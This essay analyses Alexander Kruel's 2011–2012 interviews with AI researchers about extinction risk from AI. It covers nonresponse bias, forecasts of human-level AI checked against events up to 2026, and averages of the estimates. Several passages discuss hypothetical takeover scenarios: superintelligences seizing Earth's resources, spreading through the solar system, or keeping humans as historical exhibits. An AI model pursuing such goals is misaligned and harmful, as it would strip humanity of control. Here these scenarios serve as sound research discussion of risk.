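The line between transition and extinction is also blurry. William Uther, in *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, asked what people mean when they worry that someone connected to a machine is no longer "truly human". He saw no reason to accept a piece of glass that helps him see clearly but object to a computer that helps him think clearly. This is a good argument against objecting to any one device, but it doesn't show that a long series of such changes would leave anything human at the end. Carrier expected such a series and was willing to call the result extinction.

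"Voluntary" is just as ambiguous, because people can agree to every step without agreeing to the outcome. Matt Mahoney, whom Kruel interviewed for his own site, later described such a future in *The Future of AI* (Mahoney, 2025), writing that AI "will kill us by giving us everything we want". He imagined each person living and dying alone in a virtual world that grants every wish except happiness. Nobody is attacked in this future, and it would be hard to say whether the people in it had chosen their end.

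Whether a high number is bad news depends on which of these futures the person has in mind and what they think of it. Someone who dreaded the machines and someone who looked forward to them could both answer "95%". Loveland hoped people would last long enough to have successors, so his attitude was closer to approval than alarm. Dyer sounded resigned, writing about robot masters as calmly as he wrote about space travel. *Should The Future Be Human?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, tells an optimistic story that Loveland might have recognized. AIs and humans live in peace, some of them merge, and the AIs and cyborgs leave to colonize the galaxy. The humans stay on Earth or die out, perhaps because they prefer sex robots to real relationships. The post's author found that, depending on the story, he could side with either Google's co-founder Larry Page, who was relaxed about machines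 succeeding humans, or Elon Musk, who wasn't. He had previously thought that a gap in values separated the two men.

### Would machines keep some people?

Tim Tyler, the LessWrong commenter who disagreed with Legg about extinction, thought that machines would probably keep some humans for the information in them. He argued that a superintelligence might one day meet aliens, who could be its biggest threat. To work out what aliens might be like, it would study how intelligence arose on Earth, and humans are a large part of that history. He thought this applied even to a machine whose only goal was to make gold atoms. He didn't claim it for every superintelligence, or even for 99 percent of those that people were likely to build.

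One reader replied that a single generation of humans would probably supply more than enough data. Tyler thought exhausting the subject would take more like billions of years. Another reader answered that even an inexhaustible subject wouldn't justify keeping humans unless that was the best use of resources the machine could think of. It could learn about alien minds with fewer resources, the reader said, by studying itself and other AIs, or by designing new forms of life and experimenting on them. If it did need humans, it could raise a few. Tyler said that lost history can't be replaced, but admitted he wasn't "overwhelmingly confident".

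The machine could also keep records instead of people. Eray Ozkural, another of Kruel's interviewees, feared that even a benevolent AI might decide to "scan and archive our species for using later". The reader who came closest to agreeing with Tyler pointed out that even if the machine kept living people, its interest in history would not make their lives longer or better. A faithful reconstruction of the past would have to include the misery. If Tyler is right, violent extinction is less likely, but humans would still lose control, and the machine would keep the survivors as historical exhibits.

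*Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, on Yudkowsky and Soares's website, responds to the broader idea that people will be useful to machines. It argues that happy, healthy, free people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. Those adjectives matter because keeping a small captive population might take so few resources that even a weak reason would justify it, while letting billions of people live as they like would take far more.

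Tyler was contributing to a LessWrong thread, *Wanted the AIs will need humans arguments*, whose author was collecting such claims for a journal article. Another contributor had interviewed Vernor Vinge, the science fiction writer who popularized the idea of a technological singularity. Vinge suggested that machines might keep humans as a backup, because people would rebuild the machines if they all disappeared. But this would do little for a machine whose goal concerns gold atoms, unless people happened to build another with the same goal. A third contributor warned that the outcome could be bad even if machines needed humans, and mentioned the Blight, a malevolent superintelligence in one of Vinge's novels that also needed thinking creatures.

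## Refusals, silence and answers without a number

When Kruel published the answers from Rohrer, Finin and Hayes in January 2012, he printed eleven more replies underneath, from people he identified only as Expert 1 to Expert 11. He said they either hadn't answered the questions or didn't want their answers published. All three named people put the chance of extinction below 1 percent. Nobody knows what the other eleven would have said, and many more people never wrote back.

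### The eleven anonymous replies

The eleven gave roughly five reasons for not answering, and two of them gave none.

| Reason | Who | In their words |
|---|---|---|
| Outside their expertise | Experts 2, 4 and 7 | "a roboticist and not a futurist" |
| Too complex for a short answer | Experts 1 and 8 | "I would have to write a little essay" |
| Unwilling to speak publicly | Expert 9 | "I do not feel comfortable" |
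| Barred by an employer | Expert 5 | "there are policies in place" |
| Speculation is pointless | Experts 3 and 11 | "a waste of time" |
| None given | Experts 6 and 10 | "sorry no reply for such questions" |

Expert 4 also belongs partly in the third row. Expert 4 was "a great supporter of probability elicitation" (asking people to state their beliefs as probabilities) but thought that only well-informed people should do it. Not feeling well informed, Expert 4 wouldn't give a firm opinion in public, but added that "in private in a bar I may be more forthcoming!" The series therefore lacks an estimate from someone who took probabilities seriously, though it includes Rohrer, who admitted that he was guessing. If other careful people also declined, the published figures come disproportionately from people who didn't mind guessing.

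Expert 4's remark also raises the possibility that researchers' public answers differed from their private opinions. One LessWrong commenter thought a researcher would speak more freely at a professional conference than to a journalist. The commenter wrote that, with a journalist, the researcher would want to calm people down and then say, "look at this cute dancing robot and give us more funding." The commenter was guessing about motives, and Kruel had told everyone he wasn't a journalist, but he had also told them he wanted to publish their answers.

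Expert 5 called the questions interesting but had sold a company to a firm that didn't allow employees to take part in "this kind of exercise". Legg was in a similar position when he turned down a follow-up interview after Google bought DeepMind. He might not have given his original answer, the best known in the series, if Kruel had written to him three years later.

Expert 11 thought AI was at an impasse that only somebody comparable to Newton or Einstein could break. Until then, Expert 11 expected useful programs that "might do a really good job of guessing what movies we want to watch". Expert 11 preferred to leave both the timing and the effects of advanced AI to science fiction writers, but still made a fairly confident forecast that no existing technique was likely to produce humanlike intelligence.

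Expert 3 said more about the subject than some of the people whose names Kruel published. This person expected human-level abilities to arrive one at a time, with no clear moment when AI reached human level. Expert 3 also doubted that such an AI would be much more successful at improving itself than people had been, since many people had worked on AI for a long time and together hadn't managed to build the equivalent of even one human. This argument counts against rapid self-improvement, but it overlooks Hall's point that people can copy an AI thousands of times. Levesque, by contrast, is counted as an interviewee, though his whole answer on how likely rapid self-improvement was consisted of "Good" and one more sentence.

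### Minsky and others who are missing

Minsky, the first person Kruel wrote to, did not reply, but his silence doesn't necessarily show contempt. Kruel's first draft, preserved in *Help writing Marvin Minsky*, apologized for any intrusion and told Minsky that if he minded, he should "just ignore the rest of this e-Mail". Kruel dropped that line from the later drafts and didn't say which version he sent. One reader also warned him that most professors are inundated with email.

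Minsky was 83 then. A reader who had met him thought he was too old to be worth asking, and Kruel promised not to publish the reply if it seemed "peculiar". Withholding it would have been an exception to his later policy of posting every answer he had permission to post.

Minsky had thought about the danger. The standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which Kruel cited in the first draft, credits him with suggesting that an AI built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in mathematics, might take over the Earth's resources to build more computers. This is an early example of what Bostrom later called instrumental convergence. Minsky's silence is not evidence that he found the idea silly, though he might still have given a low number.

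The same discussion lists eighteen other people Kruel might approach, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett and Douglas Lenat, who had spent decades teaching a computer common sense. None of the eighteen is among the 36 people whose answers Kruel published. Some may have ignored him or declined, and he may never have written to others. He had already decided not to ask one of them, Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who predicted that a war over whether to build godlike machines would kill billions of people. Kruel may have had good reasons for leaving him out, but de Garis would probably have given an alarming answer. Kruel also saw no need to ask Ben Goertzel, who worked on general AI, because people already knew what Goertzel thought.

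In January 2012 Kruel wrote that he was also asking companies and groups such as IBM's Watson team and the American military research agency DARPA, and that some hadn't replied yet. Nobody from the Watson team appears in the published list.

### Thoughtful answers with no figure

Of the 28 people whose replies Kruel posted on LessWrong, only ten gave a numerical probability of human extinction, not counting Littman's "epsilon" and Cohen's "near zero".

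These gaps differ in how much they show about each person's views. Minsky's silence shows nothing about his opinion, and Expert 9's refusal shows only a reluctance to speak in public. Loosemore and Wang rejected the question, but their reasons show a good deal about what they thought. Eray Ozkural and Leo Pape accepted that AI might contribute to human extinction and said how, but gave no probability.

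Ozkural, who was trying to finish a PhD and build a general AI, wrote one of the longest answers in the series. He thought AIs with selfish or expansionist goals were "very dangerous" and "might almost certainly" interfere with resources that people need. But he wrote, "I cannot give a probability, because it is a can of worms".

Ozkural's example was an AI built to learn as much as possible about the world, which sounds harmless. To keep learning, it would need ever more computing power and physical equipment, so it might absorb the solar system and then spread to nearby stars. He didn't think rules against harming people would help, because the problem was the machine's motives. He considered even an AI with benevolent goals "a gamble at best", since nobody could predict the plans of something smarter than all of humanity.

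Ozkural gave numbers elsewhere, including dates for AI as good as people at science and engineering and a 10 percent chance that such an AI would become a thousand times faster within five years. He gave no probability of extinction because his answer depended on what goals people gave the machine, which Kruel's question didn't specify. Suppose a selfish AI has a 90 percent chance of causing extinction and any other AI has none. If 1 AI in 100 is selfish, a randomly chosen AI has a 0.9 percent chance of causing extinction. If half are selfish, the chance is 45 percent. Ozkural could have given a range, as Legg did, but a single number would have been mostly a guess about other people's engineering decisions.

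Ozkural's answer is hard to code as "worried" or "unworried". In the comments he wrote that friendly AI wasn't "such a big concern", because nobody needed artificial persons. He said scientists could instead use a powerful program that solved problems on request, and he advised against building fully autonomous agents. A reader replied that keeping a human in the loop all the time would be too slow, so many machines would be at least partly autonomous. The reader was right that people would want autonomous machines, and Ozkural's low level of concern depended on their not wanting them.

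Pape answered much more briefly that people already used AI in their war machines, so it was "not impossible that our machines will be helpful in human extinction." Taken literally, this rules out only a probability of zero, which was Hayes's answer. It also shifts the subject slightly, from machines getting out of control to weapons working as intended.

Elsewhere Pape told Kruel that people "highly overestimated" the risk, partly because of films and because scientists oversold their work. He also expected human-level machines to take at least several hundred years. He probably thought the risk was low, but someone who believes the public puts it at 50 percent could call that figure highly overestimated and still put the risk at 5 percent. When Kruel asked him to compare AI with other threats to human survival, Pape said he had no idea how.

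### What the missing answers could hide

The first group post is the best place to measure the problem, because it is a rare case in which Kruel printed the refusals next to the answers. Suppose n people answer, k of them give a probability above 1 percent, and m people don't answer. If everyone had answered, the share above 1 percent would have been

at least k / (n + m) and at most (k + m) / (n + m).

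The lower limit assumes that all the missing answers are at or below 1 percent, and the upper limit assumes that they are all above it. Here n is 3, k is 0 and m is 11, so the share could be anywhere from 0 to 11/14, or 79 percent. The distance between the two limits is always m / (n + m), the proportion of people who didn't answer, so more emphatic answers from Hayes and the others would not have narrowed it.

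Expert 3 gave no number but doubted that human-level AI would quickly become superhuman, and would probably have given a low figure. Counting that reply as an answer of 1 percent or less lowers the upper limit to 10/14, or 71 percent. Expert 11's reply doesn't justify the same treatment, because Kruel asked what would happen once somebody had built a dangerous AI, and Expert 11 only explained why nobody was about to build one. Including it would lower the limit to 64 percent.

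Even if we assume, more optimistically, that the people who refused had the same mix of opinions as those who answered, three answers are very few. If 63 percent of all researchers would have given a figure above 1 percent, three researchers picked at random would still all give 1 percent or less about 5 percent of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05).

Nobody can do the calculation properly for the whole series, because Kruel never published a response rate or a more exact count of the emails he sent than "many hundreds". If he wrote to 500 people, the 36 published interviews cover about 7 percent of them, and the limits would be 93 percentage points apart.

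It is unclear which way the missing answers would have moved the results. People who thought the subject was nonsense had little reason to reply, and the phrase "such questions" makes Expert 10 sound like one of them. But Hayes and Bentley also thought it was nonsense, and they replied at length. Researchers who were privately worried might have kept quiet to avoid looking foolish to colleagues. Most of the people who didn't reply were probably just busy.

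Summaries can also omit answers. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* counts 37 interviewees, one more than LessWrong's list, and concludes that most respondents seemed to find extinction from human-level AI implausible. That conclusion fairly describes the people who answered, but the page's examples are eleven shortened replies, labelled an arbitrary selection, and none are from Legg, Loveland, Ozkural or Pape. The only figure above about 1 percent in the eleven is Dyer's 100 percent, which was for the loss of human dominance.

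### Did the emails do harm?

Some of Kruel's readers worried more about annoying researchers than about collecting bad data. The argument began in June 2011 under his newly posted interview with Schmidhuber. Kruel offered to email Schmidhuber again to ask whether anyone should publish the recipe for a self-improving AI, saying that at worst Schmidhuber wouldn't have time to answer.

Carl Shulman disagreed because he thought a scientist might take the follow-up as "unpleasant criticism from laymen" and associate the whole subject with it. Another reader, steven0461, said it would be worse if Schmidhuber closed his mind to such concerns, though he agreed that the emails could do some good.

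Paul Christiano, who later became a leading AI safety researcher, raised the same worry after the second group post. He saw value in learning what researchers thought, but feared that asking this way would mainly make them "less receptive to serious arguments". He wanted Kruel to ask fewer and less loaded questions, and to think harder about them between rounds. In a later thread, one critic called the email a "wacky letter" full of absurd-sounding claims, and another thought the campaign was "almost certainly doing more harm than good".

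LessWrong readers disagreed about one attempt to make a better impression on the researchers. One reader, Steve Rayhawk, suggested asking them whether they knew of mathematical models of ideal AI such as AIXI and the Gödel machine. He hoped the question would help explain their opinions and slow down anyone about to dismiss the idea of self-improving AI. Another reader thought it would show that Kruel knew the field. A third replied that even fairly open-minded machine learning researchers regarded AIXI as silly, so the question would mark Kruel as an outsider. Kruel added it. Plaisted answered that his research didn't deal with such things. Loveland, retired for ten years, hadn't heard of Hutter's work and thought it looked "interesting to pursue".

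Readers' comments, like the emails, could put people off answering. The email preserved on LessWrong named earlier interviewees, so anyone who received it could look up how readers had treated them, and some did. Rohrer had enjoyed reading the earlier answers, but the recipient who joked about keeping his own answers to himself had been reading the comments. One reader asked Kruel to discourage negative comments unless they added something new. If the comments did put people off, the later interviewees may have been people who were less bothered by criticism.

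Kruel defended himself by pointing out that he had consulted both his readers and the Singularity Institute, and had never claimed to represent the institute. Readers had also voted the interviews up. Luke Muehlhauser, who became the institute's executive director in 2011, had supported the project too. Writing as lukeprog, he had asked for volunteers to help Kruel interview more researchers in *Useful Things Volunteers Can Do Right Now*, a list of miscellaneous tasks, though that didn't mean he endorsed every interview question.

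Kruel's better argument was that nobody could ask a lot of researchers about this subject "without sounding a bit wacky". Otherwise, he thought, he could either tell them to read Yudkowsky's essays, which they had no reason to do, or ask nobody and trust Yudkowsky. Christiano had suggested a third option, asking better questions, and Kruel partly did so.

There is some evidence that the emails did good, such as the professor's promise to research the risks. Nilsson also thanked Kruel for the chance to think about the questions and hoped to stay in touch. There is no comparable evidence of lasting harm, but it would be hard to find, because a researcher put off the subject by an email would probably have deleted it.

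## Forecasts made in the interviews, compared with 2026

Fourteen of the 28 people whose replies Kruel posted on LessWrong gave the years by which they put the chance of human-level AI at 10, 50 and 90 percent. Half of them gave 2030 or earlier as the year for 50 percent. Kruel told everyone to assume that no global catastrophe would halt progress. Korb called the assumptions unrealistic and said there would be disruptions.

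| Person | 10% | 50% | 90% | What the dates are for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosemore | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 | Research skills |
| Anderson | 2020 | 2026 | 2034 | Research skills |
| Demski | 2017 | 2027 | 2062 | Human-level AI |
| Legg | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 | Human-level AI |
| Hall | 2020 | 2030 | 2040 | Research skills |
| Ozkural | 2025 | 2030 | 2045 | Research skills |
| Wang | 2020 | 2030 | 2050 | Research skills |
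| Orseau | 2017 | 2032 | 2100 | Research skills |
| Carrier | 2020 | 2040 | 2080 | Human-level AI |
| Nilsson | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 | 80 percent of human jobs |
| Rohrer | 2032 | 2052 | 2072 | Human-level AI |
| Littman | 2050 | 2062 | 2112 | Human-level AI |
| Finin | 2032 | 2112 | 2212 | Human-level AI |
| Korb | 2050 | 2200 | 2500 | Research skills |

"Research skills" means AI roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, which was Kruel's later wording. Finin answered in years from the interview (20, 100 and 200), so his dates in the table are 2012 plus those numbers.

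The medians of the three columns are 2020, 2031 and 2067. AI Impacts used twenty complete forecasts from the whole series and got 2025, 2035 and 2070. It lists 2028, 2050 and 2150 for the 35 people Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed in 2011, so Kruel's respondents expected human-level AI sooner.

Legg's dates were 7, 17 and 39 years away when he gave them. The second number is 2.4 times the first, and the third is 2.3 times the second. These nearly equal ratios fit a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. Long delays are therefore more likely than in a symmetrical forecast. Legg named this distribution in a blog post that December. He gave 2028 as its mean, but 2028 was the median in his answer to Kruel, and a log-normal curve through his three dates would have a mean of about 2032.

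Other forecasts were shakier. Demski said he had doubled and halved his numbers within minutes while thinking about them.

A single event can favor one forecast over another, even though it can't show whether a 50 percent forecast was right or wrong. If human-level AI arrived in 2027, that would favor Legg's forecast over Littman's by at least 4 to 1, because Legg put 40 percent on the years from 2018 to 2028, while Littman put only 10 percent on the whole period up to 2050. It would count against Loosemore's forecast about as much as Littman's, because Loosemore left only 10 percent for any date after 2025.

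It is hard to say whether AI has already reached the level described in the question. Under the last version of the question, which Gyrodiot preserves, an AI could be better than people "perhaps unevenly", but it still had to be about as good as they are in all four subjects. AI models in 2026 have solved mathematical problems that specialists had worked on for years, but that alone doesn't show they match people at science and engineering.

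### The milestones

Kruel also asked respondents to name a milestone that would make them expect human-level AI within five years. Several did, and AI has since reached most of those milestones, at least roughly.

| Person | Milestone | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Levesque | Reading as well as a ten-year-old | Reached by 2023 |
| Finin | A well-constructed, open-ended Turing test | Arguably reached in 2025 |
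| Legg | Learning many games from what is on the screen, and transferring understanding between them | Largely reached by 2025 |
| Loveland | A "pure" learning program that wins *Jeopardy!* | Probably within reach by 2023, but without a famous match |
| Pape | Robots that beat professional soccer players | Not reached |

As an example of what reading would require, Dyer said Watson could not read a child's story and explain what the characters wanted and why they acted as they did. Large language models could do this by 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 scored better than about 93 percent of test-takers on the reading and writing part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Levesque had "no idea" when human-level AI would come, but if he was right about the five years, it should arrive by 2028, which is also Legg's median.

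In a Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a program and a person and has to tell which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) that judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when the researchers told it to play a persona. The judges could talk about anything, but only for five minutes, so someone with a stricter idea of "well constructed" could still want a longer test.

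Finin's milestone fits badly with his dates. If human-level AI always follows a passed Turing test within five years, then

P(test passed by 2027) ≤ P(human-level AI by 2032),

and Finin put the second probability at 10 percent. So either something happened that he should have thought unlikely, or the test is a poorer guide to human-level AI than he supposed. Loveland kept the two apart. He thought a program would pass the simplest form of the test in perhaps 20 years, but that full replacements for humans would probably take over a century. He also said that experts usually expect things too early. His own forecast for the Turing test was about seven years too late.

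Legg had only said that success across many games would mean "we'll be getting close". DeepMind's early game-playing programs learned Atari games from the screen, but the company trained a separate network for each game. In 2022 it introduced Gato, a single network that played Atari, captioned pictures, chatted and moved a robot arm. In November 2025 it announced SIMA 2, which played many three-dimensional games from the screen image and could apply an idea from one game, such as mining, to a similar task in another.

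In his December 2011 post, Legg also predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned rather than programmed. After eight years, a LessWrong reader thought that researchers had rudimentary versions of each ability but hadn't combined them. Others later proposed Gato as the system Legg had in mind. Gato was over two years late and couldn't process audio, but the prediction described the field's direction very well.

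Anderson made a similar forecast about language, giving a 50 percent chance that a program would understand it as well as a 14-year-old by 2018, and a 90 percent chance by 2022. She thought such a program would be worth hundreds of billions of dollars. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Anderson had a high standard for understanding and might not think a language model meets it, but few people in 2012 would have guessed either the date or the value as accurately.

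Ozkural correctly expected training to be the most expensive part of building an AI, though his estimate of $10 million for basic science was low. By 2023, training one leading model cost over $100 million. Nilsson didn't think there was a single milestone, but he thought the work of Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Ng and Jeff Hawkins on learning in many-layered networks was "on the right track". Hinton's group later won the 2012 ImageNet contest.

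Littman proposed, with a question mark, "slightly subhuman intelligence" as a milestone. He expected the last five years before human-level AI to be "pretty boring" and compared them to a person's development between 12 and 17, though a reader replied that those had been some of the most exciting years of his own life.

### Tromp and the mathematicians

Tromp didn't expect AI to match people at science, mathematics, engineering or programming in his lifetime. He thought these subjects needed "too much real-world understanding and social interaction".

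Tromp had some record as a forecaster. In late 2010 he won a longstanding $1,000 bet by beating a computer at the board game Go. Just over a year later he lost a match to a stronger program. A LessWrong reader who described the bet thought Tromp had picked almost exactly the right year for computers to overtake him, though with a good deal of luck.

His forecast about mathematics failed within fifteen years. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that an OpenAI model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem by constructing a flow for which the equations break down after a finite time. The equations describe how fluids move. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, and only one of the others had been solved before.

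On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 more results. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that any of several he listed could have been "result of the year" in its area. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 open problems, with a single attempt at each and about three hours of heavy computing, and solved about 9 percent. It used its latest general model, not a program built for mathematics, so Tromp was also wrong to expect computers to stay specialized.

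Part of his argument may still hold. Solving an open problem in mathematics is a well-defined task, because a proof is either correct or not, and software can often check it. Deciding what is worth studying is less well defined, and mathematicians had already done that by posing the problems. OpenAI's results are therefore little evidence that a model could choose good problems itself.

Tromp could still be right about work that is hard to define, but he was wrong to say that all of mathematics was beyond machines. The social part of mathematics, such as making proofs understandable to other people, remains. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, spent weeks working out what one of OpenAI's proofs meant, and told him it was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help.

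Kruel had asked whether AI would ever overwhelmingly outperform people at academic research, and two of the answers seem to fit these events well. Uther expected machines to take over the simpler tasks while people moved up to deciding what research to do, as program managers do now. Gacs answered "Absolutely", but added that people would never have to admit defeat, because they would decide that whatever the machines could do was not worthy of humans. Aaronson predicted the same reaction to OpenAI's release, expecting some people to dismiss all 372 problems as "glorified contest puzzles and trivialities".

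### Littman's joke about P and NP

Littman gave a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2050, and added in brackets, "I also think P=NP in that year." A reader was more struck by his next estimate, which added 40 percent for the twelve years up to 2062. Littman explained that he had mostly been "cheeky", but had also drawn on a graph.

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger than P, but nobody has proved it.

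The graph was about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be given values that satisfy every condition in a list. A typical condition is "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP.

Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps. A simple trick does better. A condition on three variables rules out one of their eight combinations, so a program can pick a condition, try the other seven, and repeat with three fewer variables each time. This takes about

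7^(n/3) ≈ 1.91^n steps.

With 60 variables, the number of cases falls from about 10^18 to about 8 × 10^16. Better methods lowered the base c in c^n to 1.618 in 1985, 1.334 in 1999 and 1.308 in 2011.

In the 1990s, Littman plotted the falling base and found that a straight line fitted it well and went below 1 in 2050. At a base of 1, the exponential part disappears, leaving only polynomial time. But progress had slowed by the time he told Kruel about it, and a line through the 1999 and 2011 records doesn't reach 1 until about 2150.

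The base then fell much faster than either line. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a method that Aaronson described as taking roughly exp(n/√log n) steps. The next day Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presented another method, found by an internal Claude model, that also counts the solutions. The notation 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n. A 3-SAT algorithm this fast refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes as the claim that the worst case takes exponential time.

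To see what happens to Littman's base, rewrite OpenAI's running time as

exp(n/√log n) = c^n, where c = exp(1/√log n).

As n grows, √log n grows too, so c falls toward 1. The method is therefore eventually faster than any exponential-time method with a fixed base above 1. But c stays above 1 for every n, and the running time still outgrows every polynomial. The simpler function 2^√n is also subexponential, yet at n = 10,000 it is 2^100, or about 10^30, while n³ is 10^12.

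The base approached 1 about 24 years ahead of Littman's line, but P versus NP remained unsolved. Aaronson noted that OpenAI's earlier release did not include a proof that P and NP differ, "surely not for lack of trying". Littman had said that he had little confidence in predicting the future from a graph like that. His graph measured something real, but he had assumed that P versus NP would be resolved once the measurement reached a certain value. Anyone who expects human-level AI five years after a milestone makes a similar assumption.

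The new method isn't practical either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even its best version tries every combination unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. That number has over 39,000 digits, so no computer could store such an input.

### Hours, days or five years

Kruel asked how likely a human-level AI was to make itself vastly superhuman within hours, days or five years. The numerical answers for five years range from zero to 90 percent.

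| Person | Hours | Days | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson | 5% | 50% | 90% |
| Demski, if the AI gains computing power | 1% | 5% | 90% |
| Demski, if it doesn't | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero |
| Carrier, for an AI built at once | Near zero | Near zero | 33% or more |
| Finin | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Littman | "Epsilon" | "Epsilon" | 1% |
| Rohrer | Below 1% | Below 1% | Below 1% |
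| Hayes | Zero | Zero | Zero |
| Anderson | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Franklin told XiXiDu that the chance of an AI becoming superhuman within hours or days was "Essentially zero", since it would need a long period of development. Schmidhuber called the chance high for the next few decades. Uther said he had been connected to the internet for years and was not yet superhuman.

Carrier and Hall thought the speed at which a human-level AI could improve itself depended on when it was built. Hall imagined such a program in 1970, when all the world's computers together might just have been able to run it, leaving it without the computing power to improve itself. By 2050, he thought, improvement would probably be trivial. Carrier raised his estimate for a jump within days from near zero to 90 percent or more if the first human-level AI came fifty years later, when a single room might hold the equipment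 it needed. By this argument, people who expect AI to arrive late should also expect it to improve quickly.

Korb thought the method mattered more. If people built AI by copying a brain in fine detail without understanding it, he put the chance at about zero, because neither they nor the machine would know what to change. If they built it through better design, he expected a "Singularity" in which machines improved far beyond people, but he said the speed was "hard to guess at". Today's neural networks fall between these two cases. Engineers understand how to train them but not much of what goes on inside, and a model can help improve the training without understanding itself.

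Hayes's reason was that a program which learns becomes better informed but no more intelligent. This now looks wrong, because developers have since found that training a network on more data often improves its performance on tasks it was not trained on.

Nothing since 2012 has properly tested the five-year forecasts, because the five years start when a machine can match professionals at general reasoning, and it is unclear whether anyone has built such a machine yet. Even with an agreed starting date, the result could depend on whether the AI gains more computing power, which is the only difference between Demski's two answers for five years, near zero and 90 percent.

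### Nilsson's answers taken together

Nilsson gave more of these probabilities than most interviewees, so readers can check his against each other. His 0.01 percent chance of extinction this century works out to about 1 in 8,000 if somebody builds superhuman AI.

Some of that AI might arrive too late to do its damage before 2100. But Nilsson gave even odds of human-level AI by 2050, which puts the chance of superhuman AI by 2055 at 0.5 × 0.9, or 45 percent. Counting only those early cases, the implied chance of extinction is still about 1 in 4,500, with 45 years left for something to go wrong. If his 0.01 percent already assumes a badly done AI, as Kruel's formula did, the chance is still only 1 in 10,000 for a machine that nobody has proved safe.

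These numbers are consistent, because extinction could be very unlikely even after superhuman AI arrives. But they imply that Nilsson thought people would then be thousands of times more likely to survive the century than to die out, and he didn't explain why.

One explanation is that he wasn't thinking of a machine with superhuman power over the world. He told Kruel that he was measuring superhuman intelligence by his employment test, so a program might pass by doing accounts and driving trucks better than people do. LessWrong readers noticed that the test was loose. One joked that if holding a door open counted as a job, existing computers might pass without being switched on. Another asked whether a job held by one person should count as much as one held by millions. The abilities that would make an AI dangerous might also be needed only for the 20 percent of jobs it couldn't do.

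But his other answers suggest that he did see a connection between capability and danger. He recommended that Kruel read an article by Omohundro, thought awareness of the risks was too low, and wanted spending on safety to grow "vastly" as AGI approached. He probably expected people to do the safety work in time. If so, his 0.01 percent estimate was as much a forecast about people as about machines. It was also very confident, given that he called his answers "maybe hasty!"

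### From a date to a risk

As with Legg's answer, the overall risk is the chance that the AI arrives multiplied by the chance of extinction if it does.

A good date forecast is evidence about the chance that AI arrives, but not about the chance that it then causes extinction. Suppose somebody gave AI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2050 and a 1 percent chance of causing extinction if it did, for an overall risk of 0.1 percent. If the AI then arrives in 2027, the chance of arrival becomes 100 percent and the overall risk rises to 1 percent. Being wrong about the date can't raise the risk further unless it also changes the chance that AI causes extinction once it exists. Most of Kruel's respondents were estimating only that chance, because he told them to assume that the machine existed.

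Anderson, Demski and Legg gave even odds of human-level AI by 2026, 2027 and 2028 respectively, but they disagreed about extinction. Anderson put the chance of it at 0.00 percent, Demski at 0.1 percent and Legg at 5 to 50 percent. Being right about the date might show good judgment about AI in general, and so lend some weight to a person's other opinions, but it could not settle which of these three to believe about extinction. Forecasting extinction requires a view of what goals machines will have and whether people can stop them, in addition to the knowledge of hardware, algorithms and the people working on them that is needed to forecast the date.

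Tromp, Cohen and Plaisted were calm at least partly because advanced AI seemed far away, so a wrong date matters more for them than for interviewees who didn't rely on one. An early arrival removes that reason for calm, but it doesn't establish what probability of extinction they should give instead.

It can also change the second factor by leaving less time to prepare. Orseau thought the risk would be low if researchers first showed the world a weaker AGI and people then took safety seriously. He hoped to see that first version by 2025 and expected it to take another 5 to 20 years to reach human level in most subjects. His low estimate therefore partly depended on having those years. If people get one year instead of ten, the risk should be higher than he estimated, even if he was right about everything else.

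## What the answers show about mainstream opinion

Of the 28 people whose replies Kruel posted on LessWrong, 18 thought AI very unlikely to cause human extinction. They include Demski, who gave 0.1 percent, the same figure as Finin. Only Legg and Loveland gave it a high probability. Mainstream AI researchers in 2011 and 2012 probably did think the risk was negligible, but the interviews are weaker evidence for this than the count suggests.

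| Kind of answer | People | Who |
|---|---|---|
| A number | 10 | Anderson, Carrier, Demski, Finin, Gacs, Hayes, Legg, Loveland, Nilsson, Rohrer |
| An estimate in words | 11 | Bentley, Cohen, Franklin, Hall, Levesque, Littman, Orseau, Plaisted, Schmidhuber, Tromp, Uther |
| No estimate | 7 | Bundy, Dyer, Korb, Loosemore, Ozkural, Pape, Wang |

A few people could go in a different row. Plaisted said only that other disasters were more likely, and Tromp only that computers would stay specialized for the rest of his life. Dyer gave a number, but for the loss of human dominance rather than extinction. Schmidhuber's "low" covered only a few months, so he isn't one of the 18.

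### Ten figures and several averages

Any single number for the series depends heavily on the kind of average used. The table counts Carrier's figure as zero, Rohrer's "below 1%" and Gacs's "near 1%" as 1 percent, and Legg's range as 15.8 percent, the geometric mean of 5 and 50.

| Answers included | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| All ten numbers | 0.1% | 11.3% |
| All except Loveland's | 0.1% | 2.0% |
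| All except Loveland's and Legg's | 0.055% | 0.3% |
| All ten, with Littman's "epsilon" and Cohen's "near zero" as zeros | 0.055% | 9.4% |

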